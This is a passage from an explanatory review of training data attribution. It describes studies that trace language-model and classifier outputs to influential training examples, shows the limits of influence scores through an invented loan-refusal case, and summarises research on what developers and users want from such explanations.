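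They then searched the top 500 passages for the answers. For the factual questions, they found the answer in 55% of cases with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and 0%.

Even the figures for facts are low, considering that few people would read a list of 500 passages. The low figures have some innocent explanations. The sample may not have contained the answers, and the larger model's questions were more obscure (one was about when the Beinecke Library opened). Ruis and colleagues had also chosen the questions so that each model got half of them wrong. Still, a user who expects the list to include a source for a factual answer would often not find one.

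For the reasoning questions, the top passages often showed how to do the calculation. For all 20 slope questions given to the larger model, and 16 of the 20 given to the smaller one, the top 100 included passages that explained how to find a slope, either as an equation or in code. One such passage was a short JavaScript function that works out the equation of a line from two points. A passage that strongly influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. The factual questions mostly had no such pattern, which makes sense if each fact depends on its own documents.

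Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample and found that it did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic reasoning questions, but in passages that ranked below the top 500. They conclude that the models had learned procedures, and that developers may not need training data that covers every possible case.

Ruis and colleagues also discuss the possibility that the models might depend on a few rare documents that contain the answers and that the sample missed. The top-ranked passages would then be the most influential in the sample but less influential than the missing documents. The researchers consider this unlikely, partly because the top passages were so relevant. They also repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning, and the shared pattern of influence mostly disappeared. This is good evidence that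 the rankings did not only match the style of the questions, but weaker evidence about the rest of the pretraining data, which nobody searched.

### Stating a fact and changing the model

Keyword search beat TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but not at finding passages that change the model. A passage's effect on the model depends on what the model still has to learn from it, not only on what the passage states. If the model already predicts every word of a passage that clearly states that the Munich Symphony Orchestra is German, further training on that passage changes almost nothing.

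A passage can also score high without stating the fact, as with the Amsterdam record listing that had the highest influence score for that question. Chang and colleagues found that many top passages stated the fact, while others seemed to strengthen the model's expectations about a type of relationship, a common name or a frequently mentioned place.

What an influence ranking explains also depends on the answer it is computed for. Chang and colleagues measured influence on the correct answer, including for some questions that the model got wrong. For those questions, the ranking shows which training examples would push the model towards the correct answer, but it doesn't explain the model's mistake.

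Chang and colleagues' results also show that a small test can be misleading. They scored each method by the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first supporting sentence, so a method that always ranked one first would score 1. TRAK, an earlier method, scored a promising 0.401 when it had to pick out the supporting sentences from 300 alternatives per question, but only 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million sentences in the collection. They traced most of this drop to two details of how TRAK scores sentences, which TrackStar handles differently.

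A language model judged whether each web passage stated the fact. People who checked a sample of 200 passages found that it had wrongly accepted 13% and wrongly rejected 11%, errors too small to explain the gap between the methods. The gap narrowed as the tested models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and trained on more text, because the influential passages increasingly stated the fact. Lists of influential passages for today's much larger models might therefore look more like lists of sources, but Chang and colleagues did not test any model above 8 billion parameters.

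### A controlled check

Unlike the researchers in these language-model studies, Sindlinger and colleagues arranged their training data so that they would know in advance which passages the model had learned from. They chose a grammatical construction or a set of facts, then trained one model on all the data and another on the data without the sentences that contained it. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the removed sentences presumably explained the difference. They then used three influence methods to search for those sentences in a pool of about 5 million.

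The models were small, with up to 356 million parameters, and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammar question paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one. The researchers ranked the training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one. These are the shares of the top ten that contained the construction, for the model trained on the most text:

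| Correct and incorrect sentence | Questions | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

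K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without its final correction, did best on all four constructions. But its results ranged from 86% to 30%, so a reader could not tell how far to trust a list just from knowing that it came from a good method.

The rankings did less well on facts. A sentence counted as a hit if it named both parts of the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. At most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences were hits for a model trained on a mixed collection of openly licensed text, and at most 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. This is still far better than chance, because the sentences removed for all the facts together made up only about 1% of either collection.

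Many of the misses were indirectly relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself", but it links a boy with a masculine pronoun. In the Wikipedia model, most of the top sentences mentioned only one part of the fact. Others had the right form but the wrong content, such as a sentence about the capital of a different country.

These indirect examples may have contributed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which tested 15 grammatical constructions. For each construction, it removed influential sentences that did not contain it and retrained the model. The retrained models lost more accuracy than models trained without the same number of random sentences.

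The full Wikipedia model answered correctly on 659 of the facts that its training data supported. The model trained without the supporting sentences still answered correctly on 398 of them, or 60%. The researchers had removed every sentence they could find that named both parts of a fact, and also those that named only one part, unless that name was very common. They probably missed some sentences that used unusual spellings or nicknames, but the model seems to have guessed many answers from other information, without needing a sentence that stated them.

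The influence methods had to trace the other 261 facts, which only the full model knew. Some of these may be due to luck, since the second model also learned 158 facts that the full model had not, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, with the data in a different order. They attribute some of the second model's gains to the loss of competing answers. For example, a model that has hardly read about Warsaw is less likely to give it as the capital of the Czech Republic.

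The grammar results also have weaknesses. For "himself" and "herself", keyword search scored 100%, because the two test sentences differ only in that word. The influence methods also found such sentences nearly as often for questions where the removed data had made no difference, so their hits for this construction may reflect shared words more than what the model learned. For the questions beginning with "which", the software that labelled the sentences was unreliable. In a hand-checked sample, only 62% of the sentences it picked out had the construction, and it missed 38% of those that did.

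Ordinary users also don't have an incorrect sentence for comparison, only the chatbot answer they want explained. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone, the results were similar for facts, "there are few cars" and the "which" questions, but much worse for "himself" and "anymore".

### What the ranking establishes and what the reader adds

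Retraining can confirm an influence ranking by showing that certain examples affected a certain output, but it doesn't identify which features of those examples mattered. People who read the ranked lists supplied descriptions such as "word overlap", "a wish to go on existing" and "procedural knowledge".

Long lists are hard to read unaided, so Ruis and colleagues searched the top passages for keywords, then had a larger language model look for answers and describe how each passage related to the question. They checked the answers it found by hand. Not every list made sense. For the reasoning question whose influence was most concentrated at the top, the highest-ranked passage had nothing to do with the question. They also found that some of the similarity between lists came from the way the models set out their working, although most of it seemed to come from the method of calculation.

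The top of an influence ranking is hard to interpret without comparing it with the rest of the sample. Ruis and colleagues found that pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared among the top passages ten times as often as expected from their share of the whole sample. These pages were also over-represented at the bottom of the ranking, among the passages that made the models' answers less likely. The rankings therefore show that StackExchange pages matter for reasoning, but not which of them help.

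The pattern may also depend on the method. Schoenegger and Roth found little agreement between different families of methods, and the agreement they did find seemed to come from a mixture of shared words, similar structure and quirks of the prompts. The query also complicates interpretation, because the loss covers the wording and format of an output as well as its content. *Concept Influence* (2026) tries to avoid this by measuring influence on a single trait.

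Suppose that seven of the ten loans at the top of the refused applicant's list went to self-employed people. The ranking can show, at most, that those ten records pushed the model towards refusing her. Any claim that self-employment was the reason is the analyst's own interpretation. If 70% of the bank's borrowers are self-employed, ten loans picked at random would include about seven to self-employed people. If only 10% are, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the bank should also check the lists for applicants it approved, since Han and colleagues found the same pattern behind opposite predictions. The seven borrowers may also share something else, such as having borrowed just before a recession. To test whether self-employment mattered, the bank could change the employment status in those seven records, retrain the model and see whether it still refuses her.

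## From a ranked list to an explanation a person can read

Suppose the bank answers the refused applicant by showing her the five past loans with the largest influence scores. These records and numbers are invented:

| Past borrower | Income | Balance | Outcome | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 58 | $210,000 | $90,000 | defaulted | +212 |
| Aged 31 | $52,000 | $4,100 | repaid | −126 |
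| Aged 23 | $19,000 | $200 | repaid | +74 |
| Aged 44 | $38,000 | $1,500 | defaulted | −70 |
| Aged 34 | $47,000 | $3,500 | defaulted | +54 |

The model, trained on 20,000 loans, estimated her chance of default at about 70%. The bank used the refusal as the target, so a loan with a positive score pushed the model towards refusing her.

### What the applicant can't tell from the table

She can't tell whether a score of 212 is high. An influence score estimates the effect of removing a record only once it is divided by the number of training examples, and *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) skips that step because it doesn't affect the order. Dividing 212 by 20,000 gives 0.0106, so removing the 58-year-old's record, the most influential in the bank's data, would raise the loss on her refusal from 0.36 to about 0.371. The model would then put her chance of default at 69.0% instead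 of 69.8%, a smaller change than most people would guess from a score of 212.

Some methods produce scores that can't be converted into a change in loss. Sindlinger and colleagues, for example, rescaled every gradient to the same length, so each score is a number between −1 and 1.

The scores aren't shares of the decision either. When training has reached a minimum, the gradients of all the records cancel out, so the 20,000 scores add up to zero. The applicant also can't tell from the table how much the five records matter compared with the rest. Ignoring signs, the five make up 1.3% of the total influence if the other 19,995 scores average 2, but 57% if they average 0.02.

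The minus sign is easy to misread. The 31-year-old's score of −126 means that this loan pushed the model towards approving the applicant, not that the borrower was bad or the record faulty. Nematov and colleagues prove that, in a yes-or-no model with the standard loss, switching the target to the opposite outcome multiplies every score by the same negative number. For a 70% chance of default, that number is −0.7/0.3, so −126 becomes +294 if the target is approval. The same records therefore explain both why she was refused and why she wasn't approved, with the signs reversed. If a bank explained a refusal by showing only the positive scores, it would hide the records in her favour.

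The table also doesn't show which part of a record mattered. The formula combines all the parts into one number, so an effect from the 58-year-old's income looks the same as one from age. Nor does the table help the applicant decide what to do next, because the formula measures how her prediction depends on the weight given to somebody else's loan in training and holds her own details fixed.

Researchers can find such lists just as hard to interpret. In *From XAI to XEE*, Missier, Torlone and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. They used TracIn, the method that compares gradients at several stages of training, to explain the prediction for a 14-year-old girl in first class. The top three records were Miss Lillian Asplund in third class, a 54-year-old woman in second class and a three-year-old boy in third class, all survivors.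 The researchers could only speculate that these passengers resembled the girl in age or sex. When they traced Miss Asplund's record back to the raw data, they found that her age was missing and a script had filled one in, so if she matched the girl on age, the match relied on a value that nobody had recorded.

### Why unusual records head so many lists

The 58-year-old earned four times as much as the applicant and had more than twenty times her savings, yet this record ranks first on her list. In a simple yes-or-no model, the gradient on a record is the model's error multiplied by the record's features. The error is the predicted chance of default minus the outcome, which is 1 for default and 0 for repayment. The 58-year-old defaulted, so if the model had predicted a 2% chance of default, the error would be 0.02 − 1 = −0.98. The unusually large income and balance make the gradient even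 longer.

A long gradient increases the size of a record's score for almost any query, so the same record would appear on many other applicants' lists. A clerk's mistake can have the same effect, because if someone entered a reliable borrower as a defaulter, the model's error on that record would be just as large.

The error also explains why the 31-year-old ranks so far above the 34-year-old, although their finances are nearly identical. The model gave both about a 70% chance of default. Its error was 0.70 for the 31-year-old, who repaid, but only −0.30 for the 34-year-old, who defaulted.

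Bacha and George (2025) found this problem with photographs in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. Influence functions often returned images that looked like outliers, while a method that compares only the directions of the gradients returned images that resembled the query. Nematov and colleagues measured the problem in a spam filter. They paired each of 100 text messages with the 10 most similar and 10 least similar messages, then compared the lists of influential examples within each pair. The lists should be more alike for similar messages than for dissimilar ones. Influence functions did not show this difference clearly, because the same outliers kept appearing. TracIn did worse, returning identical lists for messages that had little in common.

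Such a record may have changed the prediction more than any other record, but it explains this refusal poorly because it would also appear in the explanations of many other refusals.

But not every odd-looking example is an outlier. When Sindlinger and colleagues examined influential sentences for constructions like "I'm not playing anymore", about 30% of those with the right construction replaced "anymore" with another word of the same grammatical type, such as "ever". Most readers would miss this connection, though a linguist would see it.

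### Correcting for general influence

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, separate an example's effect on one prediction from its effect on the model as a whole. They divide the influence score by the distance that the example moves the parameters:

relative influence = ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂) ÷ ‖H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)‖

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers. Suppose the 58-year-old's record moves the parameters by 20 units, the 31-year-old's by 7 and the 34-year-old's by 3. Dividing by these amounts gives scores of 10.6, −18 and 18, so the two borrowers who resemble the applicant now outrank the wealthy defaulter. Their scores also tie in size, because the division removes the effect of how surprising each outcome was. The applicant would no longer see that the repaid loan affected her prediction more than twice as much as the default did.

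Sometimes the surprising records are the explanation. Nematov and colleagues relabelled messages in the spam data according to invented rules, such as that all messages in French are spam, but broke each rule for about a fifth of the messages it covered. They checked that the model had learned the rules, then explained its predictions for new messages that fitted them. The supporting examples should have been messages that followed the rule, and the opposing examples messages that broke it. These are the shares of the listed examples that were:

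| Rule | Examples sought | Influence function | RelatIF | AIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in French are spam | followed the rule | 93% | 59% | 99% |
| | broke the rule | 91% | 25% | 90% |
| Short messages with a question mark are spam | followed the rule | 52% | 22% | 88% |
| | broke the rule | 74% | 10% | 80% |
| Messages with four digits in a row are not spam | followed the rule | 85% | 31% | 90% |
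| | broke the rule | 86% | 15% | 87% |

The conflicting labels gave these messages high losses, so RelatIF ranked them lower. In a bank's records, the same correction could hide evidence that staff had recorded similar cases inconsistently. Nematov and colleagues designed both AIDE and this test, so AIDE's scores are weaker evidence than the finding that RelatIF scored far below the plain influence function.

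Rescaling the training gradient itself has a different side effect. It can favor short texts, which is why Sindlinger and colleagues' lists for facts include verbless fragments. A mention of Buenos Aires accounts for little of a long passage's gradient but nearly all of a short fragment's, so the fragment can easily score higher once both gradients have the same length.

Bacha and George show that RelatIF with very heavy damping gives almost the same ranking as comparing gradient directions. They chose the simpler comparison, partly because an earlier study had found that its top examples made sense to people. That finding is a good reason to expect readable lists, but it doesn't tell us whether the lists are faithful to the model.

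### Choosing examples to suit the reader's purpose

AIDE keeps the ordinary influence scores and changes which examples the reader sees. It sorts them by whether they supported or opposed the prediction, and by whether their label matches it. The applicant's five records fill all four groups:

| | Supported the refusal | Opposed the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | aged 58, aged 34 | aged 44 |
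| Repaid | aged 23 | aged 31 |

Within each group, the software keeps only examples with extreme scores. It then picks a few of these one at a time, favoring high influence, similarity to the query and variety. Nematov and colleagues gave similarity four times the weight of influence, so the result is close to a similarity search among influential examples. This keeps most outliers off the list unless the query is unusual, in which case a similar outlier may be the example the reader needs.

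The groups AIDE shows depend on the reader's purpose. To explain a correct prediction, it shows supporting examples with both labels. For an ambiguous prediction, it shows supporting examples with the predicted label and opposing examples with the other label. To investigate a mistake, it shows all four groups.

In one test, a model mistook a photograph of a fish for a dog. The supporting pictures of dogs and the opposing pictures of fish had people in them, but the supporting pictures of fish did not. Nematov and colleagues inferred that the model associated people with dogs. They then looked at other misclassified fish and found people in those photographs too. The supporting pictures of dogs alone would have been weaker evidence for this inference.

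But somebody has to decide whether the prediction was correct, and in a disputed loan the two sides disagree about that. If the bank treats the refusal as correct, AIDE leaves out the opposing records, so the applicant would not see the record of the 31-year-old who had almost the same finances and repaid.

Nematov and colleagues also suggest that supporting examples with the opposite label work like counterfactual advice, telling the reader that the outcome would have been different if the input had looked more like them. This advice can be wrong. The 23-year-old borrower repaid, but the applicant would hardly improve her chances by earning $19,000 and keeping $200 in the bank. Favouring examples similar to the applicant makes such advice less likely. Even so, the label only records whether the borrower repaid, and the model might still have refused that borrower a loan.

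AIDE's evaluation covered only problems with two possible answers. Most of the 33 volunteers who rated AIDE had some knowledge of machine learning, and none of them saw a rival method.

### Marking the part that mattered

Bacha and George's method, training feature attribution, shows which part of a training image mattered. They compute a score for a training image and a query, then calculate how much a slight change to each pixel of the image would change the score, which gives a heat map. The same calculation on a loan record would show how much the 58-year-old's score depended on income, balance or age.

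The map depends on the query as well as the training image. For a training photograph of a person with a dog, the map highlighted the person when the query showed a person, and the dog when the query showed a dog.

An experiment by Bacha and George shows what this adds to explanations that examine only the query. They trained a model to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the corner of the training pictures of sheep. The model learned to rely on the square, so it often mistook sheep without one for cows. An ordinary heat map of a misclassified sheep highlighted the sheep, because the test picture contained no square. The most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and their heat maps highlighted the squares. A loan model could fail the same way if most borrowers who repaid had a branch code in their files that new applicants lack.

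To test the maps, Bacha and George took 50 query images and matched each with 20 influential ones. In each influential image, they kept only the 20% of pixels that the map ranked highest, replaced the rest with an average value, and trained the model on the result for one more step. The loss on the query fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20% of pixels instead, it rose by 0.083. The pixels that the maps ranked highest therefore matter for further training. However, the influential images came from a set that the model had not trained on, so the test doesn't show that the maps identify what shaped the model during its original training.

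The raw maps are noisy, so the researchers smoothed them by averaging the maps of up to 50 slightly altered copies of each image. They also cite earlier work in which some heat-map methods gave similar maps even after researchers had randomised the model's parameters, so a clear map does not prove that the method has found the cause. The reader must also recognise what the highlighted region means, which is easier when it is a red square that the researchers planted themselves.

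### Scoring examples against a concept

The loss on a chatbot's answer covers every word, so influential examples may relate to a detail the reader doesn't care about. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on a mixture of ordinary and harmful opinions and asked it about getting revenge. It gave violent advice that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. An influence function traced this answer to themes such as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

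Their method measures influence on a concept instead of on the exact words. Each layer of a language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and researchers can find a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait, which in this case they called "evil". If v is the direction and a(x) is the layer's list of numbers for the query x, the strength of the concept is v · a(x). The score uses the gradient of this strength in place of the gradient of the query's loss:

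concept influence = ∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

With this score, the main themes behind the revenge answer were historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality.

The themes come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers into features that people can name. For each feature, Kowal and colleagues added up the influence of all the training texts in which it was active, so the reader sees a few named groups instead of single texts. But they used an autoencoder built for Gemma to explain a Qwen model, so the groups reflect how Gemma represents the texts, which may differ from how Qwen does.

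To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models on four datasets, each half harmful material, then removed the top-ranked texts and retrained. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four. The results were less clear on a collection of real conversations, where the best method ranked texts only by how strongly they expressed the concept, without estimating influence. A model trained on the 5% of texts this method ranked safest scored about 0.8 out of 100 for harmfulness, compared with 2.3 for one trained on the full collection, and followed instructions equally well. Ranking 1,000 texts took 57 seconds with this method and 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, which was about as slow as an ordinary influence function.

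The simple ranking is therefore useful to a developer cleaning up a dataset, but it can't explain an output, because a text can express a trait strongly without having changed the model. Concept Influence does estimate an effect on the model, but only for a concept someone chose in advance. If a bank chose "unstable income", it could get a convincing list of records even if its model had refused the applicant mainly because of her age.

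### Describing what the examples have in common

Courts compare pieces of music by melody, harmony and rhythm separately, so a single score for each track is of limited use in a copyright dispute. Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, take the training tracks with the highest scores for a generated piece, typically 300, and measure how similar they are to one another in each musical aspect. They then compare the result with 200 random groups of the same size:

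aspect score = (similarity within the top group − average similarity within random groups) ÷ standard deviation across random groups

A score of 2 for rhythm means that the top tracks are more alike in rhythm than about 97% of random groups. ARIA compares the tracks with each other and not with the generated music, so the score describes the list without showing how the influence worked. A musician could easily misread it to mean that the tracks influenced the rhythm of the new piece. Han, Panahi and Tatar leave the causal influence of individual tracks to future work.

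ARIA also checks whether the list changes with the query. In one part of an audio generator, a gradient method ranked the training data almost identically for all 7,148 queries, with an average correlation of 0.997. The top tracks scored 29.6 for timbre, the characteristic quality of a sound, by far the highest aspect score in the study. A musician who saw the result for one song might consider it overwhelming evidence, but the method would have listed nearly the same tracks for any song. When the researchers removed the pattern the queries shared, the timbre score fell to −7.6. The method already rescales its gradients to equal length, so rescaling doesn't guarantee a list specific to the query.

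They tested this check on a piano-music model with available retraining results. TRAK had the best linear datamodelling score, 0.318, and its rankings for different queries had an average correlation of only 0.02. The other three methods scored between 0.09 and 0.15, with correlations of 0.11 to 0.13. The paper states that all four of its diagnostics rank the methods in the same order as retraining did, but the published figures show this for only two. The other two match retraining only in ranking TRAK first. The check is good at exposing a list that ignores the query, but a list that passes may still be wrong.

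### What selection hides

The applicant can't use a list of 20,000 scores, so the bank has to select which records to show her, and its choice of method changes the explanation she gets. RelatIF would move the 58-year-old's record down the list, though if that record contains a typing error, it is the one she has the best chance of getting corrected. AIDE, if set to explain a correct prediction, would leave out the record of the 31-year-old who repaid.

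Both methods would keep the 34-year-old who defaulted. That record makes the refusal look the most reasonable of the five, but it had the smallest effect on the prediction. The bank could show it to the applicant as the explanation without falsifying a record or a score. A reader who found it convincing would have learned little about how much it affected the prediction.

The bank could reduce this problem without showing her many more records. It could state its rule for selecting records, put the strongest opposing records beside the supporting ones, and give the combined effect as a change in her predicted risk. With the invented scores, removing all five records would lower her predicted chance of default by about half a percentage point. She would then know that correcting these records was unlikely to lower her 70% risk enough for approval.

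## What developers and users say they want

Choosing and presenting training examples more carefully helps only if people want to see them, and researchers have rarely asked whether they do. Much of the direct evidence comes from one team, which interviewed ten people in 2023 and surveyed 31 developers in 2024.

*Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews with ten people, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes. The team looked for people in fields that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, such as health care and employment. Six of them built models, while a doctor, another person in health care and two people in human resources only used them. Not everyone used AI for high-risk decisions. One of the human resources staff, for example, let a chatbot answer simple questions from employees.

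None of the ten participants had heard of training data attribution, so the interviewers described the idea and asked for opinions. The answers are reactions to that description, not to a list of examples. The participants also came from the researchers' own contacts. Even in a random sample of ten, finding nobody who knew the idea would be consistent with as many as a quarter of such people knowing it.

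### Developers look at the data first

The six developers mostly used standard model designs and spent their time on the data. When a model went wrong, they usually found the cause in the data. Five of the six mentioned missing entries or labels. Developers also described wrong labels, outdated records, measurements in the wrong units, dates that software had read as whole numbers, and training data that no longer resembled the cases the model had to handle.

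Influence rankings can help identify some faults in training data, as Koh and Liang showed with wrongly labelled emails. But a ranking contains only records already in the dataset, so it can't be used to identify missing cases.

One developer in health care doubted that a single example would reveal much in a large dataset and wanted information at a "collection level". Another, who worked on self-driving vehicles, pointed out that training the same model twice on the same data can give different results. This makes it hard to tell whether a change to the data fixed a bug or the second run did better by chance.

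Those who already used explanations relied on ready-made tools such as SHAP. They used them to find bugs, and the health-care developer also used SHAP to persuade customers to accept a model's advice. An explanation that reassures a bank's managers may be of little use to an applicant who wants to contest the bank's decision.

### A survey about birds and loans

Nguyen and colleagues (2024) followed the interviews with an online survey of developers. They recruited through contacts and advertisements on X and LinkedIn, paid each person €25 and kept 31 responses.

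Each developer worked through two imagined cases. In one, an app had misidentified a bird. In the other, a bank's model had made a wrong recommendation on a loan. A mock-up of a debugging tool showed the training examples most relevant to the error. The developers chose how the tool should change those examples, how it should measure the effect and how many examples it should show, up to a maximum of ten. They chose as follows:

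| Setting | Choice | Bird app | Loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the examples | remove them | 33% | 42% |
| | change their labels | 30% | 16% |
| | give them ten times the weight | 37% | 42% |
| Measure of the effect | loss | 60% | 35% |
| | probability of the model's answer | 10% | 42% |
| | probability of the right answer | 30% | 23% |
| Number of examples | ten | 67% | 61% |
| | five to nine | 23% | 26% |
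| | three or four | 10% | 13% |
| | one or two | 0% | 0% |

Nguyen and colleagues found a statistically significant preference only for the number of examples. They report a p-value of 1 for every measure, which is hard to reconcile with the choices in the bird case. Of the 30 people who completed it, 18 chose the loss, while 9 and 3 chose the other two measures. A standard chi-square test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.003, or 0.03 after correction for nine tests. The developers may therefore have had a real preference for the loss in the bird case, though not in the loan case.

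The developers' comments suggest why the bird and loan cases differed. The loss takes account of all ten bird species, but a loan model has only two possible answers, and some developers found a probability easier to interpret in that case. One wrote that the loss "is not very intuitive". If developers find it unintuitive, a refused loan applicant is unlikely to understand a score based on it.

People clearly preferred ten examples, but this preference is harder to interpret. Ten was the most that the tool allowed, so some people might have wanted more. Some also tried every setting and submitted the one that improved the model most, which would favor ten because changing ten examples probably has a larger effect than changing three. Others gave reasons that apply more widely. They said that a group of examples gave them an overview of the error and let them check their own theory about its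 cause, as long as the group was small enough to "keep the analysis manageable".

No one chose the standard leave-one-out setting, in which the tool removes a single example and measures the loss. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a need for group attribution, which gives one score for the combined effect of several examples. But ordinary influence software already lists ten examples with a separate score for each, so participants may have wanted to see ten examples without needing a combined score. The mock-up offered both, because the researchers had retrained the models with each group of examples changed.

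Developers who suspected wrong labels wanted to remove or correct training examples, while those who thought the training images were too similar wanted to add new ones. The tool couldn't offer new data because the researchers couldn't predict what each person would add, so they used extra weight on existing examples as a substitute. Several developers also wanted to see similar errors, since one misidentified bird might be a sign of a wider fault.

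The survey recorded which settings the developers preferred, but nobody had to repair either model, so the results can't show whether ten examples lead to better repairs than three. The mock-up was also more reliable than most real tools. The models had learned from only 300 images and 800 loans, so the researchers could retrain them for every example and show only those with a statistically significant effect.

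### What the four users asked for

The team's 2023 paper reports that the four people who only used AI systems had a positive attitude towards the idea of explanations based on training data, but the 2024 paper, which draws on the same interviews, says that such users are generally not interested in training data. The two human resources staff didn't know what data their chatbots had learned from, and thought this mattered little because they couldn't change the data. The doctor was curious but called looking into the data a "luxury".

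The difference probably comes partly from the questions. People who showed little interest in training data could still suggest uses for it once an interviewer described the idea. But most of their suggestions did not involve influence. The chatbot users wanted more information on the topic they had asked about, or help asking better questions. One of the human resources staff wanted the chatbot to explain why a badly worded question could not get a good answer, which requires no training examples.

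The doctor wanted to see cases similar to the patient's, to judge how far to trust a prediction. A similarity search would find these more reliably than influence scores would. The doctor had also used heat maps that highlighted the lower part of the lungs when the model diagnosed atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The maps did not explain why the model had ruled out fluid around the lung, which the doctor needed to know. An ordinary list of influential training examples covers only the diagnosis the model gave. An influence method could address the doctor's question by scoring each training example on how much more it favoured one diagnosis than the other, much as Sindlinger and colleagues did with correct and incorrect sentences.

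Time would still be a problem. The doctor said there was hardly time to look at explanations even when they were available, and called a back-and-forth exchange with the system "absolutely unrealistic". Reading ten patient records at one minute each would add ten minutes to every scan.

After the interviews, Nguyen and colleagues decided that developers were the main audience for training data attribution, because their work centres on data, and surveyed only them. The choice is reasonable for designing a debugging tool, but it means the project's only evidence about users comes from four people, all of whom used AI in their jobs. The team did not interview anyone as the subject of an AI system's decision, such as a patient or a refused borrower. Those people may have more reason than a busy doctor to spend an hour on ten records.

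### Descriptions of whole training sets

Non-experts have responded well to a different kind of information about training data. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) described entire training sets for the people who use a system. Each description includes details such as the number of examples, who collected them, their breakdown by gender and race, and any known errors.

Anik (2020) explains how the researchers prepared these descriptions in *Data-Centric Explanations*, a master's thesis on the same work. They started from datasheets, a standard form of documentation for machine-learning specialists, and chose the questions that seemed most relevant to ordinary users. They then showed a first version to 17 people, 15 of whom worked outside machine learning. All 17 liked the idea, and 14 thought the description covered enough. The researchers added detail to most of the answers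 and dropped three questions, including who funded the dataset, because people understood the answers but found them of little use.

The two machine-learning experts in this group worried that non-experts would not understand the descriptions. One also expected that a section on known problems would lead people to complain whether or not the system was fair.

Anik and Bunt then ran a larger study with 27 people. Ten were beginners, eight had a background in computing or engineering, and nine counted as experts, for which a single machine learning course could be enough. The participants read descriptions for four imagined systems, designed to recommend bail decisions, recommend university admissions, recognise facial expressions and identify speakers. The researchers put obvious warning signs, such as small samples and uneven demographics, into the bail and facial-expression descriptions.

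Participants trusted the systems less when the data looked flawed, giving those systems a median trust score of 26.5 out of 42, compared with 31 for the others. They gave the data descriptions a median of 6 out of 7 for giving an idea of the data, whether or not the descriptions revealed problems, and beginners rated them as highly as experts did. Most participants therefore seem to have based their trust on what the descriptions said and not just on having them, although five of the 27 said that having any description raised their trust.

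These ratings don't settle the experts' doubts. The participants said the descriptions were clear, but the questionnaire measured their opinions, not their understanding. Anik and Bunt also had no comparison group that saw the systems without descriptions, because they chose to spend the time on covering more kinds of system.

We can learn little about influence scores from people's approval of these descriptions. A description covers the whole dataset and stays the same for every decision. If the bank told the refused applicant that only 300 of its 20,000 past borrowers were under 35, she would understand the figure without help and could see that the data included few people her age. An auditor could check the figure by counting. Two of Anik and Bunt's participants made this kind of comparison with their own demographic group, and 18 of the 27 named demographics as the most influential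 part of the description.

An influence score of +212 has no familiar unit and applies to only one prediction. To test it, an auditor would need to retrain the model. A list of five borrowers can't show a loan applicant how many people her age the bank left out of the training data. The researchers could drop a question that readers found unhelpful and still describe the dataset accurately, but a bank that drops an influential record because it confuses people changes its account of the decision.

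### Creators, readers and companies

The interviews and studies so far concern people who want to judge or improve a model. Wührl and colleagues consider a wider range of groups with an interest in the text that chatbots learn from: creators, readers, publishers, platforms and AI companies. They argue that no single attribution method can serve them all.

Some of their interests conflict directly. Writers may want the highest payment for their work, while the companies that distribute it want to keep the largest share. Publishers largely oppose the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, while many authors support it. One person can also be on both sides, like a writer who expects payment for her books but uses an image generator trained on other people's pictures.

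The groups would also have to agree on which outputs need attribution. A chatbot needs no source for saying that grass is green but clearly needs one for repeating a newspaper's discovery, and many cases fall in between. Wührl and colleagues therefore propose that the people affected negotiate the requirements for each use, such as fact-checking or help with creative writing. Developers could then build a system to those requirements and test whether it meets them.

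This framework is based on a literature review and does not measure what anyone wants. Wührl and colleagues deliberately give no figures for how common each interest is, because interests vary too much within each group and published sources probably over-represent those with the means to make their case, especially in court. Their idea of attribution is also broader than influence, since it includes any acknowledgement that a system used a work.

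For many creators, disclosure is the more immediate problem. Wührl and colleagues attribute the current protests mainly to companies' failure to reveal whose work they used. A novelist needs to know whether her book was in the training data before she can ask how much it influenced an answer.

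## Experiments in which people were shown training examples

Experiments can test how people judge a prediction when they see training examples beside it, while surveys and interviews record what people expect from an explanation. Most researchers who have run such experiments chose examples that resembled the query. Their experiments show how people react to a similar past case, but can't show whether influence scores help, because participants didn't see any.

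### Influential water pipes

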